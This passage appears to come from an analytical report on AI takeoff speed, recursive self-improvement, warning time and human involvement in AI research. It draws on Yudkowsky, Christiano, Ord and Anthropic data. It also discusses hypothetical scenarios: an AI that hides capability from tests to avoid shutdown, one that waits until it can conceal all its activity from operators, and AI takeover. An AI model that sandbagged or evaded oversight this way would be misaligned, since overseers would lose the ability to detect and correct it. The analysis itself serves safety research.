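The unknown factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise productivity by that much.

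To estimate the actual rate, the researchers compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The two models are 16 points apart. Studies from around February 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic staff later reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

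Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, which is probably too high, and it comes from a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Engineering is also only part of research, so making engineers four times faster would raise research output by less than four times. This suggests the true figure was below 9%.

Averaging over 16 points has the opposite problem. Suppose productivity rose by 5% a point for the first 12 points. To reach four times its starting level by the end, it would have to rise by about 22% a point over the last four, well above the threshold. The researchers think the effect has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

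The first factor may be the weakest, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely and the threshold depends on them. The next table shows the threshold under four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
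| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, the 9% would meet the threshold. But the assumption about research effort may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises again.

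The conclusion that AI had not reached self-sustaining acceleration is a reasonable best guess, but the calculation doesn't justify much confidence in it. Progress can be fast even when the result is below 1, because the test holds computing power and staff fixed, and in reality both have been growing very quickly.

### Whether ideas run out too soon

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the hypothesis's assumptions about growth. It argues that a takeoff that leaves humans far behind would have to continue while intelligence grew by several orders of magnitude, and that rapid growth usually stops long before that. For example, world population had been growing faster than exponentially when a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but at the end of 2026 it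 is a little over eight billion.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept increasing its research effort as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

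Modellers who take an explosion seriously can accept all of this. Their usual starting point is an equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which *L* is the amount of research labour:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

The constant *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. *β* is above zero and corresponds to Thorstad's fish analogy, because ideas get harder to find more quickly when *β* is larger. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is below 1, so percentage growth slows.

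But suppose AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the efficiency of the AI then doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The exponent becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the growth rate rises. If *β* is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and the growth rate falls. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the dispute is about whether the research workforce grows quickly enough to compensate.

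One objection is that copies of an AI aren't worth as much as a growing team of different people. A commenter raised it in an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to the sceptics by Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, arguing that separate researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies can retrain and come up with new ideas, and that a company hiring more and more humans has to accept less and less talented ones. The commenter replied that a few copies of one engineer might work well, but a company staffed entirely by them would share all that engineer's blind spots. Both sides have a point, and the answer affects *λ*, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. The same commenter caught an error in an estimated range for the returns to research, whose lower end should have been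 0.82, not 0.082. The threshold is 1, so the corrected range of 0.82 to 2.42 still includes both outcomes.

Thorstad makes a stronger case that a short stretch of evidence can show little. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design, citing the gap between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replied that this was a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Bostrom had modelled an explosion by supposing that AI capability had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the history of chips contradicts the assumption of constant effort. A similar objection applies to the modellers' equation, which keeps *λ* and *β* the same while *A* grows a thousandfold or more.

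Another of his arguments is less convincing. He observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, citing Elo ratings in chess and Go among other examples. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so linear gains in those two games could equally count as exponential improvement. His examples from protein folding and weather prediction don't have this problem.

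Thorstad's arguments support the conclusion that nobody has shown that acceleration would last, which is weaker than his claim that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Davidson and Kirk-Giannini separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. Someone who claims only that there would be a few very fast years does not have to answer every objection to growth over many orders of magnitude.

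### Spurts and computing bottlenecks

A process that passes the test today may fail it next year, because elasticities can change. One reason is that AI may not speed up every part of a process. If it can speed up nine-tenths of the process without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, and therefore to cause "growth spurts". For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency, and any further improvement has to come from somewhere else.

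Experiments are the bottleneck that gets the most attention. Researchers have to train models to find out whether a new training method works. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If thinking can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Attempts to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive. Human judgement could also be a bottleneck if AI remains poor at choosing what to work on.

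METR has tested what happens when AI agents get a larger budget to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training many people compete to make faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Interviews with human contributors suggested a cost of about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. The agents' results look like a spurt, but they come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

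Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs. If most future discoveries are like that, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could make excellent discoveries that it can't use. But developers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because they expected to have more chips every year, and with a fixed supply they might have looked for different ones. Nobody has tested this with a fixed supply of chips for long enough to know.

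### Rules for "sustained"

Forecasters should first state whether they predict a high growth rate or a rising one. A high rate can be defined by a number and a period, such as ten times the old pace for two years. A rising rate also requires a minimum number of model generations, because each new model provides only one growth rate, and one rate can't show a rise. If growth rates fluctuated at random, three in a row would be in rising order one time in six, four in a row one time in 24, and five one time in 120. Four generations is a sensible minimum, and five is better. A model should count as a new generation only if its predecessor did a stated share of the research behind it. Several releases from the same training run should count as one generation.

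If each generation takes six months, the five generations this rule requires take two and a half years. Someone worried about a hard takeoff may not want to wait that long for a result. They can make a claim about a high growth rate instead.

The most useful measure of the total gain comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). It is the number of years of AI progress, at recent rates, that better software alone could fit into one year. Davidson and Houlden guess that a software-driven explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting in more than three years of progress and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, which are among the rates Cunningham and colleagues list, three years of progress multiplies effective computing power by roughly 1,700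 to 3,400. That is a reasonable minimum for "sustained", since no single trick is likely to produce it. The claim should also name some tasks that AI must become able to do, because Thorstad could fairly object that a thousandfold gain in effective computing power is not a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

To tell a feedback loop from a spurt, we need to know what else changed. Suppose a company's algorithms start improving ninefold a year instead of threefold. If the company also bought enough chips and hired enough people for its research effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, a return to research of 1 would eventually produce the same speedup without any help from AI. The record should therefore include staff, research compute and generation time as well as capability.

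An experiment would be more informative. A laboratory could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with equal computing budgets, and measure how much each group improves the next system. Repeating this with each generation of models would show whether the advantage from a better model was growing or fading. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue for targeted experiments because they think the existing evidence for increasing returns is suggestive but depends on poor data and doubtful models.

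The claim also needs a rule for failure. A fair rule is that the claim fails if percentage growth, adjusted for changes in staff and computing power, falls for two generations in a row before the total gain reaches the stated minimum.

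## Separating speed of improvement from lack of warning

A takeoff could meet every condition for fast and sustained growth without surprising anyone, and slow progress can catch people unprepared. Warning depends on what people know beforehand and how long they have to act on it. Past technologies include examples of each combination of speed and warning.

| | People could have seen it coming | It surprised most people |
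|---|---|---|
| Fast | Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | High-temperature superconductors, 1987 |
| Slow | Chess programs | Aeroplanes |

Three of these cases come from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. The first intercontinental missile cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. But a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have worked out that the first rocket with enough range would also break the speed record by a wide margin.

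There was no such clue before the jump in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a new material superconducted at over 90. Chess programs, by contrast, improved so evenly that a single point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph.

Aeroplanes took sixteen years to get from hops of a few hundred feet to a non-stop Atlantic crossing, yet hardly anyone had expected powered flight. In his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky recounts that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that it was fifty years away. The brothers flew two years later, and four years after that some eminent people still thought it impossible.

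Smoothness is a different property from speed and warning. Progress is smooth, or continuous, if it never jumps well above its earlier trend. The missile was a jump that a careful observer could have predicted, and the aeroplane surprised people although it improved gradually. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, rightly separates continuity from speed but wrongly describes continuity as a measure of "surprise".

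### Why smooth growth can be very fast

In early 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If it doubled every four months, a one-hour horizon would grow without any jump to eight hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three, which is about three months of full-time work.

Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* describes how a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. If those AIs did AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that a takeoff without any jumps would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than five. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a takeoff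 to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Many people nevertheless call a smooth takeoff "slow", following Christiano. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, has complained that the word now misleads people. Christiano compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. If the original took 150 years, the AI version would take between 18 months and 15 years.

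Arnold suspects that a smooth takeoff would usually finish sooner than a sharp one. If AI gets steadily more useful, developers can use it to build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff they get little help from AI until near the end. Arnold worried that officials would hear "slow takeoff" and assume they had plenty of time, so he proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Some readers replied that no pair of words carries enough information, and that people should say how many years they expect between named levels of ability. The readers are right about claims that somebody has to judge later, because a government can't work out how long it has from the word "smooth" either.

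### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay about takeoff speeds, and the two then argued for several hours in an online chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is mostly about whether the years before a takeoff would look unusual.

Christiano thought people would get warning, because he expected weaker AI systems to transform the world first. Developers compete to build useful things, and a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and nearly as valuable, so somebody will probably build it first. In the chat, he described AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. People would notice the early doublings. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that they could then test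 systems slightly below the human level and get governments involved before the worst dangers appeared.

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system has some precursor, but he doubted that people would learn much from it. An hour before its chain reaction started, the first nuclear reactor was almost working, but nobody got useful power from it. Some abilities also matter only once they are complete. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. He also didn't expect useful AI to transform the economy first, because he thought regulation would hold it back. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little if approval takes years.

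Yudkowsky's best argument is that a smooth trend doesn't show where the dangerous step is. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. In the comments on *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, one reader pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had roughly followed the existing trend in perplexity. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that nobody could have used that trend to predict which abilities would appear at which score. If perplexity fell by one point a year, an AI might be useless at 80 and able to take over the world at 79, and the graph would look the same as in any other year. Yudkowsky added that people could read the danger off such a graph only if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets.

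Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could choose a measure he did care about, such as jobs done or money earned, and Christiano would predict gradual change in that too. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't quite answer the point, because we can't tell from steady growth in revenue how much AI will be earning when it first becomes able to overpower people.

Christiano's best argument is that a slow explosion should come before a fast one. If a system could "go foom in a day", years earlier there should have been one that could do it in a month, and it would already have done so. He also asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than as soon as it was about as fast as they were.

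Yudkowsky answered with his chain-reaction comparison from 2008, in which a tiny change in the multiplication factor separates fizzling out from exploding. But a reaction with a factor of 1.001 needs about 690 rounds to double. Each round takes a fraction of a second in a reactor, but if each round meant six months of building a new AI system, doubling would take almost 350 years. So crossing the threshold is abrupt only if the rounds are very short or the multiplication factor quickly climbs well above 1. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect both. He imagined a project that found a working design, gave it 100 times more computer chips and ran some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster than a person's. The disagreement is then about whether anyone would find such a design before the rest of the industry had built weaker versions of it.

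Yudkowsky thought somebody could, because inventions often come from a small group working on something slightly different from what everyone else is investing in. Christiano thought that was much less likely in an industry spending enormous sums on every promising approach. But he would expect a hard takeoff if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. According to Scott Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

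Christiano forecast "crappy coding assistants", then slightly better ones, and eventually a large increase in the speed of coding. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported fits that pattern. It is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had said he would not be very surprised if coding AI stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Both men expected fairly steady progress until late in the process, so they struggled to find anything to bet on and eventually settled for a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

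### How to measure a jump

A claim that AI will jump ahead of its trend should specify the size of the jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures that size in years of progress at the past rate. If a score usually rises by 10 points a year and a new system scores 60 points above the trend, that system is a six-year discontinuity.

The choice of trend can greatly change how many years of progress a jump represents. The power of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons raised it to around 4,500. That jump equals about 5,600 years of progress if the old trend was a constant percentage gain, or about three million years if it was a straight line.

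Jumps are harder to measure when growth was already accelerating. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace measured this as a jump of roughly 400 years of progress when she assumed that ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, and against that curve the jump was only 11 or 13 years. Similarly, a smooth but accelerating rise in AI capability could look like a huge jump to anyone who expected exponential growth, so forecasters need to choose the curve before the data arrive.

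Anyone testing for a jump also needs to choose which quantity to measure, because a jump in one may not appear in another. Nuclear weapons brought a very large jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

Grace found ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at once, and about a third of her trends contained at least one. The proportion is probably lower for technology in general, because she and her colleagues looked for trends that people suspected of containing jumps. More usefully for anyone watching AI, jumps often come with a change of pace. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump can warn of faster progress to come.

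### The argument that no alarm will sound

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay makes a more pessimistic claim about warning. It begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed to leave.

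He predicted that no such alarm would precede artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. There might be many signs, but people would always be able to argue about what they meant, until somebody had a working AGI. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory article, lists signs people once proposed, including victory at chess and Go, passing the Turing test (passing for human in conversation), making art and driving cars. AI has now done all of these, and none of them produced general agreement that AGI was close.

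This record supports Yudkowsky, although some of the signs were bad ones. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. A better sign might persuade more people. The argument is also about agreement on what a sign means, but testing a claim only requires its supporters and critics to agree on whether the sign appeared.

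Even that requires people to commit to predictions beforehand, which they rarely do. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that scores on a test of ambiguous pronouns, then at 50 to 60%, would not reach 80 to 90%. Within months a paper reported about 70%.

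### How many months an alarm would give

Warning time is the time between a signal and a dangerous level of capability, both specified in advance. We can calculate it for Christiano's picture, in which research keeps doubling in speed. A baseline year is the amount of AI progress made in an ordinary year, before any speedup. Suppose that each baseline year of progress doubles the pace, and that AI becomes dangerous after ten more baseline years of progress once the pace reaches twice the ordinary rate.

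At a pace of 2, the next baseline year of progress takes 6 months. The pace doubles with each baseline year, so the following two take 3 months and 1.5 months. Ten baseline years take just under 12 months in total, and so would a hundred. An alarm that goes off at a pace of 2 therefore leaves about 12 months, an alarm at 4 leaves 6, and an alarm at 8 leaves 3. People who wait for stronger evidence lose half of their remaining time each time the pace doubles.

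Each row of the next table after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Months left at pace 2 | At pace 4 | At pace 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| The pace climbs gradually during each baseline year instead of doubling at the end | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| The pace doubles every two baseline years | 23 | 11 | 5 |
| The pace stops rising at 8 | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| AI becomes dangerous after two baseline years instead of ten | 9 | 3 | 0 |

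Smoother growth cuts the warning by more than a quarter, because the pace starts to climb immediately. A limit on the pace helps most when the alarm comes late, and could come from the minimum generation time that Ord expects.

The bottom row shows Yudkowsky's objection in numbers. If AI becomes dangerous sooner than expected, an alarm at 8 goes off on the day the dangerous system arrives. Measuring the pace can't rule this out, so anyone making the claim has to name both the alarm and the dangerous ability, such as taking over a well-defended computer network without human help.

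### Warning to the laboratory and warning to the public

A process that takes months gives useful warning only to people who know it has started. Enrico Fermi, who led the building of the first nuclear reactor, was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. By the last months before the reactor ran in 1942, he knew how to produce one. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima in 1945.

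Part of the argument over smooth and sudden progress comes from this difference in viewpoint. When Yudkowsky said that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, had "suddenly popped into existence one day", he was comparing it with assistants already available to the public, not with OpenAI's own prototypes. The same progress may have looked gradual inside the company. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined a similar path to AGI, in which one organisation combines pieces that many others already have and the public sees AI go "from 0 to 10000 seemingly overnight".

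In the original example, suppose the public learns about each alarm four months after the laboratory does. The public then gets 8 months of warning from the alarm at 2 and 2 months from the alarm at 4, and hears about the alarm at 8 a month too late. Quarterly reports would not fix this, because once the pace reaches 8, the remaining progress fits into a single quarter. Reports can also leave out what outsiders most need, as happened in 2026 when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

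A claim about warning should therefore specify who receives the warning. One version might be: "Fewer than three months will pass between the first public report that AI research is moving at twice its 2024 pace and the first AI system that can do the named dangerous task." Warning to the laboratory needs a separate claim, timed from when its staff first see the figures. For governments, one of Arnold's readers suggested counting from when senior officials first take the prospect of AGI seriously, which could be long after the reports are public.

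The laboratory might not get its warning either. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If the AI expects people to switch it off once they know how close it is, its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for the year it takes to reach 800. An alarm based on test scores would not go off during that year. Records of how much computing power the AI used, and for what, would be harder for it to fake.

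## Deciding whether a takeoff with humans involved counts

People and AI systems now build new AI systems together. If progress became extremely fast while people were still choosing the research problems, some observers would call that FOOM, and others would say that the AI had not improved itself. Judging the claim requires a rule about human involvement, and in 2026 people who talk about recursive self-improvement (RSI) follow at least three different rules.

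### Three rules in use

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the strictest definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They reserve RSI for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and they say Anthropic has not reached that point. Full autonomy matters to them because people would no longer set the pace of progress, which would depend on how much computing power the AI had and how quickly it found more efficient methods. In Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues agree that the effects would probably be largest if AI did all the research, but they also count partial forms of recursive improvement, such as AI producing better training data for the next model.

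Ord's rule is the most inclusive. He calls a loop RSI whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, even if the gains soon fizzle out. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that Yudkowsky's seed AI would have rewritten its own code without people, perhaps a thousand times in a day. The AI companies now describe thousands of human researchers getting a little help from AI, then more, until AI mainly drives the process. A definition that required the AI to work alone would miss nearly all of that progression. The drawback of Ord's rule is that almost any AI contribution satisfies it. One of his examples is a DeepMind system that found a slightly quicker way to multiply matrices, which he guessed might make the next generation of chips 0.1% faster.

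The third rule ignores who does the work. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term RSI and apply their test for self-sustaining acceleration instead. People may take part, but the speedup can't come from hiring more of them or buying more chips. Two other papers from 2026 take a similar approach:

- *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where a gain in AI's research ability adds more to future research than the growing difficulty of the work takes away. Its "reproduction number" does the same job as Yudkowsky's *k*, and no particular level of intelligence marks the crossing.
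- *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

Other well-known people's definitions of RSI span the same range. According to a July research note from METR (2026), Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy use the term for any feedback in which AI contributes to better AI, while the researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed the literature from Good onwards and found that most of the terms were never used again after they were coined.

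The three rules give different answers about the same company in the same month.

| Rule | Question | Anthropic in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Can AI design and build its successor without people? | No |
| Inclusive | Does AI help to improve AI at all? | Yes |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Would progress keep speeding up with staff and computing power fixed? | Probably not yet |

The strict rule has two weaknesses. It doesn't guarantee speed, because an AI that needed forty years to build a slightly better successor on its own would pass. It can also be hard for outsiders to apply, because a company may keep researchers it no longer needs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate automation from "automatability", their term for AI being able to make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Regulation or habit could keep human researchers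 employed for years after AI reaches that point.

### How closed is the loop?

"Without people" can also refer to two different processes. The online forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls them easy and hard RSI. In easy RSI, AI replaces the human researchers and trains a new model from scratch, as if GPT-5 trained GPT-6. In hard RSI, a system redesigns itself and keeps all its memories and goals. "Hard" here is unrelated to hard takeoff, and easy RSI could be just as fast. The poster suspects that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks.

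The poster also claims that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment, meaning goals that the developers did not intend, because the system never creates a successor whose goals might differ from its own. This removes only the risk to the AI's own goals, which would not help people if those goals were already bad for them.

One respondent objected that the cases form a continuum. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes most of the code used to improve Claude Code, so that loop is already partly closed.

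Surveys of the research have tried to grade such loops. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use two scales. The first is what changes: a single answer, the model, the software around it, the environment it learns in, or the "improver", their name for the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. The second is where the feedback comes from. For a coding agent, the options would look like this:

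- *Human-steered*: an engineer reads the code and says what is wrong with it.
- *Environment-grounded*: the code runs, and the tests pass or fail.
- *AI-facilitated*: another AI model judges the code.
- *Evolving*: the system revises its own standards for judging code as it gains experience.

Liu and colleagues count a loop as recursive only if it improves the process that makes the improvements. A system that used the same method to produce a thousand successively better coding agents would not qualify. Yudkowsky made nearly the same distinction in 2008 between getting better at a task and getting better at improving. Whether a loop is recursive is independent of how much humans are involved, so a system can run without any human feedback and still change only its answers. We therefore learn little from hearing that a laboratory is "90% automated" unless we know which 10% of the work humans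 still do.

### What people still do at Anthropic

Favaro and Clark published unusually detailed figures on how much people are still involved in AI development at Anthropic. In engineering, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but people still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and recognise dead ends.

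By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

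Claude has improved most at tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so this result isn't a reason to expect a 52-fold speedup in training real models.

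Claude can also run a longer project if people define it. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

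The evidence about judgement is harder to interpret. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With only 129 cases, the margin of error on the second figure is about eight percentage points either way.

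In these cases, the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions came out better only about 20% of the time. If a session contained only these two kinds of decision, the 64% model would give the better suggestion most of the time only if the researcher chose badly in more than two-thirds of them, which seems unlikely for a professional. Claude is getting better at spotting a bad direction, but these figures don't show that it could set the direction itself.

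### Whether human goals disqualify it

Sceptics argue that a process in which people choose the goals is not self-improvement. Newman, Khan and colleagues report that some observers consider AI's role in research a "mundane extension of existing software tools" (*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). Compilers and search engines also help people build better versions of those tools.

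In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be. Every improvement loop needs a signal of what counts as better, and something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful. AI has improved so quickly in coding and mathematics because a computer can often check the answer. Salvaggio argues that a loop closed off from new direction would start to repeat itself. He cites a summer 2026 study in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the experiments but didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. This is good evidence about the models tested, but such results have tended to go out of date within months.

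Ord expressed a similar doubt to 80,000 Hours, saying that even instantaneous programming might not bring advanced AI much closer, because the hard part of research is working out what to build.

Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that work. The company also suspects that research taste is another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. The first argument is persuasive for the months between major ideas, but less so for an explosion that has to last many rounds, which would probably need several such ideas.

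A different reply accepts that the word "self" may be wrong and says that the danger depends mostly on speed. Ord described four dangers to 80,000 Hours, and three of them would be present however much people contributed:

- AI's abilities could improve faster than the research and government measures meant to control them.
- Society could lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems before stronger ones arrived.
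- If the leading laboratory fitted five years of progress into one, a rival that had been one year behind could end up about five years behind at the old pace.

The remaining danger does depend on who does the work. If an AI with unintended goals built its successor, it would have a reason to pass those goals on, and each later generation might inherit them. People who inspect every generation have some chance of noticing this. Ord thinks today's gradual process looks somewhat safer than Yudkowsky's picture because people can respond to problems and study the systems as they develop.

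A judge should record what people do but should not rule out a takeoff just because they were involved, since ten years of AI progress in twelve months would be an emergency even if a human had approved every experiment.

### How much human work can slow a takeoff

The next question is how fast progress can go while people still do some of the work. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives a first answer. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that stays at human speed, and suppose everything else runs *s* times faster. Then

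total speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and people spent 10 of those days choosing problems and judging results. If AI does the other 90 days of work 20 times faster, that work takes 4.5 days. The project now takes 14.5 days, so it is about 6.9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup cannot exceed 10 times.

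| Share at human speed | Rest runs 20 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

The formula is most useful against claims based on an impressive speedup in one stage. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about AI in chip design, gives the example of a team that spends a fifth of its time writing or editing a design. If AI makes that stage 20 times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster.

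Anthropic has already seen this effect. When Claude began producing much more code, human code review became a bottleneck. Employees working with the models also came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue.

Anthropic's 80% code share would be the wrong input for the formula, though, because it counts lines of code, and the formula needs shares of working time before the speedup. Shares of time measured after the speedup are misleading too. In the 100-day project, the human work takes 10 days, which is 10% of the original total but 69% of the new total of 14.5 days.

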